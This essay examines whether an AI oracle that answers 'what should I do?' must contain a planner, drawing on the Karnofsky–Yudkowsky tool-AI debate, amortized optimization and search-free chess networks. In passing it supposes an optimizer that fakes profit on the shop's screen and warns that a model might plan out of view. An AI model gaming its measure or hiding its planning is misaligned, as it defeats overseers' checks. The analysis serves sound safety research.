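# Amortized policies and explicit search in answering "what should I do?" questions

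## The argument that advice requires planning

In the literature on artificial intelligence (AI), an *oracle* is an AI system that acts only by answering questions. It doesn't operate machinery or spend money, and it affects the world only through what people do with its answers. The idea has long appealed to people who worry about powerful AI, because an oracle looks easier to control than a system that acts directly.

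According to an old argument, a system can reliably answer "what should I do to achieve X?" only by searching through possible plans, predicting where each would lead and picking a good one. This is planning even if someone else carries out the plan, so worries about planners would also apply to systems that only give advice.

Trained neural networks raise a problem for the argument because they can produce a strong chess move or decent advice in one pass through their layers, without a search procedure that anyone wrote. A network may search in a way that is hard to detect, or the search may have been finished before anyone asked the question. To judge how networks affect the argument, we first need to know which step they call into question.

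### Two kinds of question

Suppose a woman owns a shop that loses money every month, and she can consult an oracle. If she asks, "What will happen if I raise my prices by ten per cent?", her question is descriptive, meaning that it is about what is or will be the case. She has named the action, and the oracle only has to predict its result. If she asks, "What should I do to bring the shop back to profit?", her question is prescriptive, because she has named a goal and wants to be told which action to take.

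Two short programs that Holden Karnofsky wrote in May 2011 show the difference exactly. Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, included them in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The two were debating whether a very capable AI could report its predictions and do nothing else (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). The first program, in an email of 13 May, has two lines. It gives a prediction function some data and one hypothetical action, then prints the prediction. The second, sketched five days later, uses the user's request to build a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. It then loops through every possible action, predicts and scores each outcome, and reports the action with the highest score.

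Write $f(a, D)$ for the predicted outcome of action $a$ given data $D$, and $U$ for the utility function. The two-line program returns $f(a, D)$ for an action the user chose. The loop returns

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} U(f(a, D)),$$

which is the action, out of the set $A$ of all possible actions, whose predicted outcome scores highest. Both programs use the same predictor. All that separates the descriptive oracle from the prescriptive one is a score and a loop.

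Tallinn pointed out on 15 May that a trivial "master" program that keeps querying the predictor would turn it into a powerful optimizer. The shop owner could even do this program's job herself, by asking the descriptive question about every change she can think of, writing down the predicted profits and choosing the largest. She would then be searching over plans herself, using a predictor that contains no such search.

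You can't reliably tell from a question's grammar whether it calls for a prediction or a plan. For example, "What would a good business consultant tell me to do?" is worded as a request for a prediction, but a correct prediction of the consultant's words would be a plan for the shop.

### The four premises

No one author has set the argument out in numbered steps, but the pieces that people have offered since 2008 fit together like this:

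1. A good answer to "what should I do to get G?" is one whose results, if the asker follows it, score well by G.
2. The possible plans are very many, and good ones are rare.
3. Finding a rare good plan requires generating candidate plans and evaluating their consequences.
4. A system that generates and evaluates candidates in this way is a planner with an objective.

The conclusion is that a reliable adviser contains a planner.

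Premise 1 is close to a definition. It excludes advice that sounds professional but leaves the shop bankrupt. However, it obscures a difficulty, because the system needs some representation of G, and "back to profit" omits much of what the owner cares about, such as not burning down the shop for the insurance money.

Simple arithmetic supports the part of premise 2 that says there are many possible plans. If the owner faces thirty separate decisions, about opening hours, suppliers, staff and so on, with three options for each, there are $3^{30}$ combinations, or about 200 trillion, before she considers the order in which to do things. A program that checked a million combinations a second would need six and a half years to check them all. The claim that good plans are rare is less secure. If the shop's only problem is that its prices are too low, a large share of those combinations will fix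 it. Good plans are rarer when the goal is harder, so the argument is stronger for hard goals.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The reasoning behind it is that a random plan will nearly always be bad, so something has to tell good plans from bad ones, and a plan is good because of its consequences. This is plausible, but it is an inference from what makes a plan good to how a system must find one, which is a separate question.

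Whether premise 4 is true depends partly on what "planning" means. If it just means choosing actions by evaluating their predicted consequences against an objective, the premise is nearly trivial. People who object to it usually take "planner" or "objective" to mean something more than this, and the early debate centered on that difference in meaning.

### Oracles and tool AI, 2008 to 2012

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued that an oracle "needs goals in order to decide how to think". He was answering people who wanted to build one because they believed it would need no goals. In his view, it has to plan what to learn, distil what it observes, and find an answer among all possible responses, and each of these requires hitting a narrow target. His example was a person who hears "what time is it?" and says "7:30". The person relies on a highly optimized brain, a watch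 they chose to buy, and a skill of turning the head that they learned in infancy, even though answering doesn't feel like pursuing a goal.

This claim is wider than the four premises support. The time of day is about as descriptive as a matter can be. The search Yudkowsky describes is also largely over ways of thinking, such as which problem-solving strategy to use, and an oracle might do plenty of that without ever comparing two plans for a shop. The watch example also has an implication he did not pursue there, since nearly all the optimizing in it was finished years before anyone asked the time.

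In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012, Karnofsky called the passage vague and complained that it did not address the alternative he had in mind, "tool AI". Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the term to the exchange with Tallinn. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which, as he understood it, scores multiple routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky said that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, based on the existing data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool gives the user a summary of the calculation, along with likely intermediate outcomes and other high-scoring actions.

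Tool AI still involves planning. Karnofsky, the argument's best-known critic, wrote that intelligence seemed to him, though he was not highly confident, to inherently involve considering multiple possible actions and assigning a score to each. This is roughly premise 3. He rejected the description in premise 4. He thought it was a category error to speak of such a program as "wanting" something, because neither calculating the best action nor displaying it is an instruction to maximize anything.

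Tallinn had already doubted that goal-free systems would be so easy to distinguish. In the 2011 emails he suggested that an oracle might have an implicit goal, such as maximizing the probability that its answer is true, and that nearly every AI system has sub-functions explicitly designed to maximize something. Karnofsky answered that people at the Institute had often made this argument to him, but never in a way that made sense to him except for programs that rewrite their own code or collect their own data, and the two did not pursue the point much further.

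They were probably using the word "goal" for different things. Karnofsky's loop has an objective in a thin sense, since one of its variables is called the utility function, but this does not mean that the program would act to bring about the high-scoring outcome. Later definitions have tended to use the thinner sense. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) does not require an explicitly represented objective function or a particular algorithm for what he calls agentic planning. A system only has to come close enough to planning, at some level of abstraction, to justify similar predictions about it. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) goes further and counts an oracle as agentic if it breaks down a goal, evaluates partial results and revises its plan, even without access to an outside environment. Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents only by whether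 the program executes the plan, whereas under the 2026 definition an oracle can be agentic without executing anything.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, quoted the loop in full and objected that no real program could run through all possible actions. Google Maps doesn't check every route. He wrote that if he had to design it, he would start with A* search, a standard method that explores a network of roads using an estimate of the distance still to go. Faster variants guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best one. So the route depends on the algorithm as well as the goal.

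Yudkowsky's better example was the Rubik's Cube. Predicting consequences is easy there, because any program can work out where a sequence of turns leaves the cube, but finding a short solution is hard. With 18 possible turns at each step, there are roughly $10^{25}$ sequences of twenty turns. By his account, researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position takes at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Karnofsky had told Tallinn that the prediction function was the only part of his design that had to exceed the abilities of current humans and computers. The cube is a counterexample, because finding a short solution is hard even with perfect prediction.

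That is good evidence for premise 2 but weaker evidence for premise 3, because the amount of search a problem needs evidently depends on how much the solver already knows. In A*, the better the program's estimate of the remaining distance, the fewer dead ends it explores. With a perfect estimate it would hardly search at all, since it could take the turning with the lowest total at every junction. Yudkowsky noted that nobody has a perfect estimate for the cube, but neither man emphasized this dependence in 2012.

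Yudkowsky's reply ends its treatment of the loop with four components that he called "magical", by which he meant only that nobody had said how they work:

- a grasp of the user's utility function
- a world-model that yields the consequences of actions
- a planning element that selects a good path by some means other than trying every action
- a function that explains the result to the user

Premise 3 is about the planning element. Karnofsky's loop had made it look like the easiest of the four.

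In the comments, Karnofsky tried again with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run. He proposed a program that would compute an approximation to AIXI's optimal policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions, and print it in readable form. Users could ask the program about the policy's effects, but it would contain no code for carrying the policy out. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI's formula scores only the system's own sense data, so nobody could use it to ask for a change in the outside world. By such a standard, the shop owner's best plan might be one that makes the accounts on the screen show a profit. This difficulty is implicit in premise 1, and it arises however the system finds its plans.

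Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that he had once thought the tool-agent distinction was a strong candidate for why AI experts seemed unconcerned, but had changed his mind. The change was about what the experts were thinking, which is a separate question from whether advice requires planning.

### Choosing the plan and carrying it out

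In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed the subject again in a written conversation. Ngo imagined a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked, "By what criterion is it selecting the plans that humans look at?" He argued that if the plans are good, something picked them out from the bad ones, and he saw no reason why it should matter that a human retypes the result.

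The following year, *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) made the same point in terms of the number of possible plans. In it, the LessWrong writer Raemon paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth asks him to picture a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work, before anyone has chosen or acted on one. He then says that "the hard part lives in the choosing of the plans". In his view, the space of plans is exponentially large and most plans don't work, so people are wrong to imagine that they could ask an oracle for 100 plans and find half of them reasonable. Wentworth also holds that most of the plans that do work are unfriendly to human values, which is a separate claim about danger and needs its own argument.

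If Wentworth is right about where the difficulty lies, Karnofsky's tool and agent differ only after the hard part is done, because both first find the best action. The shop owner can change her opening hours or ring a new supplier, but she doesn't know which of the 200 trillion combinations to carry out. An oracle that tells her has already solved the harder problem.

Ngo tested this reasoning in a comment under the dialogue by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, writing a Shakespeare-level poem, solving the Riemann hypothesis, and taking over the galaxy. He observed that the argument has the same structure each time, and that for chess it clearly fails to show that training for the task produces a dangerous agent. This leaves open what makes curing cancer different. Ngo was challenging the inference to danger, so a defender of the four premises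 can accept the chess example. Good chess moves are rare and the usual programs find them by search, so those programs do contain planners, although the planners are harmless.

Another commenter made this defence, writing that for all of Ngo's tasks, most programs that we can imagine would need to search through actions and evaluate the consequences. He added that chess was the only task on the list that anyone then knew how to solve with a program, and that chess programs do use search. This is rather weak support for premise 3, because it relies on one game and the limits of what people can imagine.

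### The objection from direct answers

Suppose the shop owner takes her accounts to a retired retailer who has seen several hundred failing shops. He reads for a minute and tells her to drop the two slowest product lines and renegotiate the lease. His advice is right, and he reached it by recognizing the kind of trouble she was in and knowing the remedy for it. As far as anyone can tell, he did not generate candidate plans and compare their predicted profits.

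Ngo had raised the general point with Yudkowsky in 2021. He said the visual cortex does not appear to choose which objects to recognize by weighing the consequences, and asked why the same couldn't be true of how a planning system chooses which plans to output.

A network trained on many solved or scored cases can answer a new one with a single evaluation that takes little compute. Researchers call this an amortized policy. Language models extended this possibility to advice in general. According to *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the vast majority of a GPT model's computing power goes toward continuing a sequence of text. One can phrase many general problems as special cases of that task, so such a model could in principle become arbitrarily intelligent without being an agent.

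The objection rejects premise 3, that finding a good plan requires generating candidates and evaluating them. It is compatible with premises 1 and 2, since her good plans are still the ones that lead to profit, and they may still be rare. The objection succeeds only if the advice stays good on cases unlike the ones the adviser learned from, since otherwise the adviser is only repeating plans that somebody else found. It also requires some assurance that the adviser is not doing a hidden search. Carlsmith warned that a model like GPT-3 might do something like agentic planning while it generates text, and that this need not be directly visible in its outputs.

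Yudkowsky gave Ngo two answers, which support different conclusions. The first was that a non-consequentialist planning system would be "nonwet water". On this view, the plan itself steers towards an outcome, and would do so even if it came out of a time machine with no thoughts in it. That may well matter for safety, but it contradicts the conclusion of the four premises, because such a machine would produce good plans without containing a planner.

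His other answer was that a cat's brain is full of pattern-lookups with "no obvious immediate search element", yet they all point towards catching the mouse because evolution built them and each failed pounce adjusted them a little. This answer comes close to giving up premise 3 as a claim about what happens at the moment of the pounce, but keeps it as a claim about how the cat became good at pouncing.

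Yudkowsky also described to Ngo problems where one looks for an input that gets a high score after passing through a result function and then a scoring function, the same structure as Karnofsky's loop. He wrote that he "would certainly have learned very new and very exciting facts about intelligence" if someone showed him that such problems "were in fact not about search problems like that". A network that gives good advice in one pass casts doubt on a narrower claim, that a system must search when the question arrives in order to answer a search problem well. It doesn't show that the owner's problem isn't a search problem, since the problem has its 200 trillion combinations and its score however the answer is produced.

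## What it means to amortize a decision

Karnofsky's loop and the retired retailer might give the shop owner the same advice, but the loop would work it out from scratch for her shop, while the retailer did most of the work years earlier, on other people's shops. Both methods have exact definitions, and many real systems combine them.

### Solving each case or fitting a policy

Let $s$ stand for a situation, such as the current state of one shop, and $a$ for an action. $Q(s,a)$ is a number for how good it would be to take action $a$ in situation $s$, so it rolls the loop's prediction and score into one. *Direct optimization* takes each situation as it comes and computes

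$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) calls this the max-Q problem. When another shop owner asks for advice, $s$ changes and the calculation starts again from scratch.

*Amortized optimization* starts from a policy $\pi_\theta$, usually a neural network, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Training chooses the parameters once, to make the average loss as small as possible over a distribution $p(s)$ of situations:

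$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s)}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(s), s)\big].$$

At runtime the system only evaluates $\pi_{\theta^*}(s)$, without using $Q$. Amos calls such a model "fully amortized", and his definition rules out any access to the objective. The terminology is a bit awkward because a "direct optimizer" is a system that searches, even though the amortized policy is the one that answers directly.

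The loss $\ell$ depends on what the trainer has. If the trainer has solved cases, the loss can be the squared distance between the policy's answer and the known best answer, $\lVert a^*(s) - \pi_\theta(s)\rVert^2$. If the trainer has no solutions but can score answers, the loss can be $-Q(s, \pi_\theta(s))$, which pushes the policy towards answers that score well.

The training method affects what the policy learns. Suppose some struggling shops would do well with either very low prices or luxury prices, but would fail with anything in between. A policy trained to minimize squared distance to examples of both remedies will drift towards the average, which would fail. A policy trained on scores can settle on either remedy, though Amos warns that it can also get stuck on an answer that is better only than similar answers. Squared distance also counts an error of a given size the same whether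 it costs the shop a little or ruins it.

If the solved cases come from watching an expert, the trainer may not know $Q$. Researchers call this behavioural cloning, and Amos can treat it as amortization only by assuming that the expert was optimizing something. The expert would have done any planning, so a cloned policy could pass on good plans even though no objective for them appears in its computation or training code.

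### From inference to action

Amortizing a cost ordinarily means spreading it out. The term "amortized optimization" comes from research on inference, which answers descriptive questions by working out what is probably true from limited evidence. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) described algorithms that "invest computation upfront" so they can answer a wide range of later queries quickly.

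Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, argued that the human brain does something similar. They called standard inference algorithms memoryless because answering the same question twice takes them as much work as answering two different ones. To see whether people are different, they told 146 volunteers that an enemy was trying to bribe the officers in a military hierarchy. An officer would defect with probability 0.7 if their superior defected, and 0.3 if the superior stayed loyal. The volunteers then guessed whether particular officers would defect, given what others had done.

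One of the harder questions contained an easier one. Among volunteers who saw the easier question first, Gershman and Goodman could partly predict answers to the harder one from the earlier answers, with a correlation of 0.28. They found no significant correlation among those who saw the easier question afterwards. In a second experiment, seeing the easier question first also made people faster at the harder one, relative to a comparable question. The correlation is weak, and reusing one stored conclusion is closer to keeping notes than to training a network. But earlier work still makes later answers easier to compute, which is the basic idea of amortization.

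Amos uses the term for any optimization problem that someone must solve repeatedly with different inputs. He traces it to variational inference, which turns inference into optimization by searching a simple family of probability distributions for the best fit. He also notes that researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, had independently developed amortized methods without using the name.

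Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written in 2022 at the AI safety company Conjecture, brought the distinction into arguments about AI risk. His standard example of direct optimization is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations while deciding on a single move. His examples of amortized optimization are the "model-free" methods of reinforcement learning, which use rewards during training to update a policy or a table of values and then apply it. Millidge writes that with unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best action, while an amortized one would converge on the best estimate of the solution that its training data support.

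That comparison fits imitation better than training on scores. Training on scores can reinforce answers better than any in the data, so with unlimited training and a large enough network, a policy trained on $Q$ could converge on $a^*(s)$ in the situations it is trained on.

### The amortization gap

Real policies fall short of this. The *amortization gap* is the amount by which the policy's answer scores below the best available one:

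$$\text{gap}(s) = Q(s, a^*(s)) - Q(s, \pi_\theta(s)).$$

It can't be negative, because $a^*(s)$ is by definition the highest-scoring action.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) defined and measured the gap for inference in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. Variational autoencoders are networks that learn to describe each image with a few hidden variables. One part of the network, the encoder, takes an image and outputs a probability distribution over those variables in a single pass. Cremer and colleagues compared this distribution with the one they got by running an optimizer separately on each image.

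The total shortfall has two parts. The approximation gap comes from restricting the answer to a simple family of distributions, and the amortization gap comes from using the encoder's output instead of the best member of that family. If the retailer had to give all his advice in one sentence, he could have both problems, because one sentence may be too short to cover everything and he may not choose the best sentence.

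For handwritten digits the two gaps were about equal, at 1.43 nats for approximation and 1.34 for amortization (a nat is a unit of log-probability). For small photographs they were 14.75 and 37.47 nats, so amortization accounted for most of the total gap on these harder images. A larger encoder cut the amortization gap on pictures of clothing from 4.22 to 3.09 nats.

All these measurements are on images that the networks had trained on, so a policy can have a substantial gap even on familiar cases. A larger network might close the gap, but *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an over-expressive encoder generalizes worse, and that limiting its capacity can keep the whole model from overfitting its training images.

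Policies for controlling robots have the same kind of gap. Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, plotted this gap for a simulated hopping robot. The policy network's output was far from the optimum, but the difference in score was fairly small, and they report that such errors have only a minor effect on the finished policy's performance. The errors did more harm during training, by keeping the robot from trying some of the best actions.

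### When training pays for itself

Whether amortization is worthwhile depends on the number of questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sells advice to small shops, and that searching for a good plan costs it $2.01 in computing per question. It could instead search for answers to 200,000 sample questions, at a cost of $402,000, and spend another $98,000 fitting a network to the results. A direct answer from the network costs one cent. The company has then spent $500,000 on training and saves $2 on each question, so it breaks even after

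$$N = \frac{500{,}000}{2.01 - 0.01} = 250{,}000 \text{ questions.}$$

If only 10,000 customers ever ask, the company has spent about $500,000 on answers that would have cost $20,100 with search. If a million ask, it has spent $510,000 instead of $2.01 million.

This assumes that the direct answers are just as good. If the amortization gap makes each one worth $1 less to the customer, the net saving halves and the break-even point moves to 500,000 questions. If each is worth $2 less, the training cost is never recovered. A slightly worse plan could easily cost a shop thousands of dollars, so saving $2 on computing would be a poor reason to skip the search. Amortization makes more sense for decisions that are frequent and individually low-stakes, or that have to happen fast, such as adjusting a robot's joints many times a second.

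Amos reports that an encoder like the ones above processes a batch of 1,024 images in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving the same problems from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. Training the rest of the model requires solving such a batch at every step, and a large model may need millions of steps. A million batches would take about 93 days by direct optimization and under seven minutes with the encoder.

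In other settings, he writes, learning the amortized model often takes more computation than solving the original problems would have. He also stresses that amortization doesn't "magically solve otherwise intractable optimization problems". In most successful applications, standard methods could already solve a single case reasonably well, and the difficulty was solving so many.

One of his safeguards is to check each direct answer and use a slower solver when the answer is poor. This works well when checking takes little computation, as when confirming that numbers satisfy an equation. Checking a plan for the shop is harder because the company needs the prediction function again to predict what the plan will do.

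### How AlphaZero combines the two

A policy and a search can also train each other. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go by playing against itself. Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) extended nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero.

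One network does the work of a policy network and a value network. Given a position $s$, it outputs a probability $P(s,a)$ for every move, called the prior, and a value $v$ that estimates the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. MCTS then runs a number of simulations, 1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero's training. Each simulation starts from the current position and works down the tree of continuations, at every step taking the move with the highest

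$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move $a$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that took it. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the search explores. The prior appears only in the added term, which shrinks as a move gets more visits. The search therefore favors moves with a high prior at first and moves with a high average value later.

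Suppose $c_{\text{puct}} = 1$ and, using invented numbers, the search has run 100 simulations from some position. Move A has a prior of 0.5, an average value of 0.10 and 60 visits, so its total is $0.10 + 0.5 \times 10/61 \approx 0.18$. Move B has a prior of 0.1, an average value of 0.05 and 4 visits, so its total is $0.05 + 0.1 \times 10/5 = 0.25$. If no other move has a higher total, the next simulation tries B.

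When a simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the program evaluates it once with the network instead of playing the game out to the end. It attaches the new priors to that position's moves, then goes back along the path, adding one to each visit count and updating each average with the new value.

After the last simulation, the program converts the visit counts at the current position into probabilities,

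$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}},$$

and uses them to pick its move. With $\tau = 1$ the probabilities are proportional to the visits, and as $\tau$ approaches zero the program always plays the most visited move.

These probabilities are also the training data. After each game of self-play, the program stores every position along with its search probabilities and the final result $z$. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce

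$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid s)\log P(s,a) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Reducing $(z-v)^2$ brings the value estimate closer to the actual result, and reducing the logarithmic term brings the prior closer to the search probabilities. The $c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ term keeps the parameters small, which helps prevent overfitting.

Suppose move B ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits. With $\tau = 1$, its training target is 0.75, although its prior was 0.1. After training on many positions like this one, the network gives such moves a higher prior. The next search reaches them sooner and can use more of its simulations to explore what comes after them.

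In Amos's terms this is amortization from solved cases, except that nobody knows the true best move. The network instead copies the output of a search that it guided. Silver and colleagues report that the search probabilities usually select much stronger moves than the raw priors do, so the network usually has something better than its own output to copy. During self-play, the program also adds random noise to the priors at the current position so that the search can try moves the network would otherwise have ruled out.

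Training the network takes an enormous amount of search. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its three-day run, which at around 200 moves a game comes to more than 1.5 trillion simulations. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialized chips to generate games and only 64, of a newer type, to fit the network.

Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* that visit counts are a rather crude record of a search. If a search is too short to find the good actions, most of its visits go to bad ones, and training on the counts then makes the network more likely to choose those bad actions. They instead train the network on the values that the search estimated, so it learns a low value for a bad action however often the search visited it.

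One test of the idea used an environment with eleven states in a chain and 100 possible actions in each, many of which end the attempt. With few simulations per decision, the proposed method was much more reliable than an AlphaZero-style learner, which had trouble retaining which actions were safe. Both methods succeeded with many simulations.

### Borderline cases

Unlike a single pass through a network, Karnofsky's loop generates candidates and evaluates them. Practical searches like MCTS also use earlier results to decide what to try next, and their answers tend to improve with more computation at runtime. Many systems have only some of these features.

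| System | Candidates | Evaluation | Iteration | Can it use more runtime computation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lookup table | None | None | None | No |
| Policy network, one pass | None written by designers | None written by designers | None | No |
| Value network, one step ahead | Every legal move | Learned value of each result | None | Not without looking further ahead |
| Best of *n* sampled answers | *n* answers | A separate score | None | Yes, with a larger *n* |
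| Iterative amortization | One, repeatedly revised | The objective's gradient | Yes | Yes, with more revisions |
| Chain of thought | Only if the text contains them | Only if the text contains it | Yes | Yes, with more text |
| AlphaZero with MCTS | Many continuations | Learned value | Yes | Yes, with more simulations |

A complete lookup table would list the best action for every situation. Its amortization gap is zero and it only has to find the right row at runtime, so it is a counterexample to premise 3 if that premise is about what happens at runtime. Nobody could build one for chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, puts the number of possible positions at around $10^{47}$. Even at one atom per entry, the table would use roughly a thousandth of the atoms in the Earth. Gershman and Goodman noticed a milder form of this problem in people, for whom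 storing every inference may take too much memory. A trained network has far fewer parameters than there are positions, so it has to rely on similarities between positions, which also lets it choose actions for positions that were not in its training data.

Choosing moves with the one-step value network is explicit search. The program tries each legal move on an imaginary board, has the network rate the resulting position, and plays the move with the highest rating. The search is only one move deep, but the ratings reflect how similar positions turned out in training.

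In a close variant, the network scores every move in a single pass, without constructing the resulting positions, and the program plays the highest-scoring one. Whether this counts as amortized depends on the definition. The Conjecture essay lists Q-learning, which works this way, among the amortized methods. By Amos's definition, a program that takes the maximum of $Q$ at runtime is solving the max-Q problem, so only the scores are amortized.

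Iterative amortization comes from Marino and colleagues. An ordinary policy network maps the situation straight to $\lambda$, the numbers that describe its proposed action: $\lambda \leftarrow f_\phi(s)$. Theirs also receives its previous proposal and the gradient of the objective $\mathcal{J}$, which shows how small changes to the proposal would affect the score:

$$\lambda \leftarrow f_\phi(s, \lambda, \nabla_\lambda \mathcal{J}).$$

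It repeats this for several steps. Amos calls such models semi-amortized, because they use the objective at runtime. This may let them adapt to a new objective. If the shop owner decides that she also wants to keep all her staff, the feedback changes and so can the advice. An ordinary policy trained for profit would keep recommending layoffs unless its trainers had made the goal one of its inputs.

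However, $Q$ is usually a learned estimate, and Marino and colleagues found that a more flexible optimizer is better at exploiting errors in $Q$, choosing actions that score well only because the estimate is wrong. They had to penalize uncertain estimates more heavily to keep training stable. So a smaller amortization gap under a faulty $Q$ can lead to worse real-world results.

Best of *n* samples several answers from a policy and keeps the one that scores highest. If 5 per cent of the policy's answers are good and the scorer is perfect, one sample succeeds 5 per cent of the time, 20 samples 64 per cent and 100 samples more than 99 per cent. If only one answer in a trillion is good, 100 samples will almost certainly all be bad. Good plans are rare among all possible plans (premise 2), but the policy makes them much more common among the plans the system considers.

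Whether best of *n* counts as planning depends on the scorer. If the scorer predicts what would happen to the shop under each plan, the system chooses by consequences. A scorer trained on which answers readers liked might compare only how convincing the answers sound.

Chain of thought is harder to classify because it can do different things. A language model produces each word or fragment with a pass through the network that takes little compute, but each pass can use the text so far as input. The model may list three plans for the shop, work out what each would do to profits and reject two of them, which is effectively a search. It may also just explain a recommendation that it would have given anyway. Millidge, writing before companies trained models to reason at length, thought that prompting for a chain of thought drew out "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability". Chain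 of thought is not explicit search, even when the text contains candidates and evaluations, because no designer wrote the procedure.

These cases form a spectrum because a case can have some of the features without the others, and because several of the features are matters of degree. Best of *n* with *n* equal to one is a policy. AlphaZero can move along the whole range with no change to its network. After a handful of simulations, the visit counts mostly follow the prior, so the program plays much as the network would alone. After many thousands, they depend mainly on the values that the search has found. No particular number of simulations in between separates amortization from search.

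## How game-playing networks perform with search removed

An AlphaZero-type program can play without search by choosing the move its policy network rates most probable. Because only the search differs, comparing this player with the full program is a fairly direct test of premise 3, the claim that finding a rare good plan requires generating candidates and evaluating their consequences.

Researchers usually report the results as Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. If one player's rating is $D$ points higher than another's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

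$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}.$$

A rating lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 points about 91 per cent. The scale has no natural zero, so a player rated 2400 isn't "twice as good" as one rated 1200. Ratings from different groups of players aren't directly comparable.

### AlphaGo Zero's network alone

After AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, Silver and colleagues trained a larger version for about 40 days on 29 million games of self-play. They entered both the full program and its network without search in a tournament of Go programs, with five seconds per move. The full program's rating was 5,185 and the network's was 3,055.

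A gap of 2,130 Elo points implies that the network would score about one point in 200,000 games against the program it came from. This figure is an extrapolation, since nobody would play enough games to check it, but search clearly added a great deal to the program's strength.

The network did much better against older programs. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, was rated 3,144 with its search running on 176 graphics processors. The bare network's expected score against it is 37 per cent, so the 2017 network, using a single pass per move, played nearly as well as the 2015 program did with search. Against AlphaGo Lee, the 2016 program that beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, the network's expected score is only about 2 per cent.

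This comparison may somewhat understate how well an amortized policy can play. Silver and colleagues built the network to guide a search, which can recover from a poor prior by visiting other moves, so they had no particular reason to make the network play well alone.

### A network trained to play without search

Researchers at Google DeepMind later trained networks for that purpose. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from Lichess, an online chess site, and labelled the positions with Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that relies on search. In each of about 530 million positions, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move and estimated the chance of winning after it. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion labelled moves, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24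 years to produce.

They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict three different things:

- An *action-value* network takes a position and one move, and outputs the estimated chance of winning after that move. To play, the program scores every legal move and picks the highest.
- A *state-value* network takes only a position. To play, the program uses it to look one move ahead.
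- A *behavioural cloning* network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, having learned from Stockfish's top choices. It names a move in one pass.

Ruoss and colleagues call all of these players searchless, and none of them examines a sequence of moves. But looking one move ahead is still explicit search, and the action-value player also compares candidate moves. Only the behavioural cloning player picks a move without comparing the alternatives one by one. The study's main results come from action-value networks, so they show how well a program can play without examining sequences of moves, and are weaker evidence of how well it can play by choosing a move directly.

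The largest network had 270 million parameters in 16 layers. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, when playing blitz, a fast form of chess, against people on Lichess. But its rating was 2299 against other programs on the site.

Memorization can't explain much of this. Chess games soon leave familiar positions, and only 14.7 per cent of the test positions also appeared in the training data, mostly from the first few moves. Another test used 10,000 chess puzzles, and 1.33 per cent of their starting positions appeared in the training data. The largest network found every move of the solution in 95.4 per cent of the puzzles, almost the same share as AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move.

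#### Why the rating fell against programs

The two ratings are not on the same scale, because few people on Lichess play against programs and the two groups' ratings can drift apart. This makes the 596-point difference harder to interpret than it would be on a single scale, where it would be enormous. The samples were also fairly small, at 174 games against people and 228 against programs.

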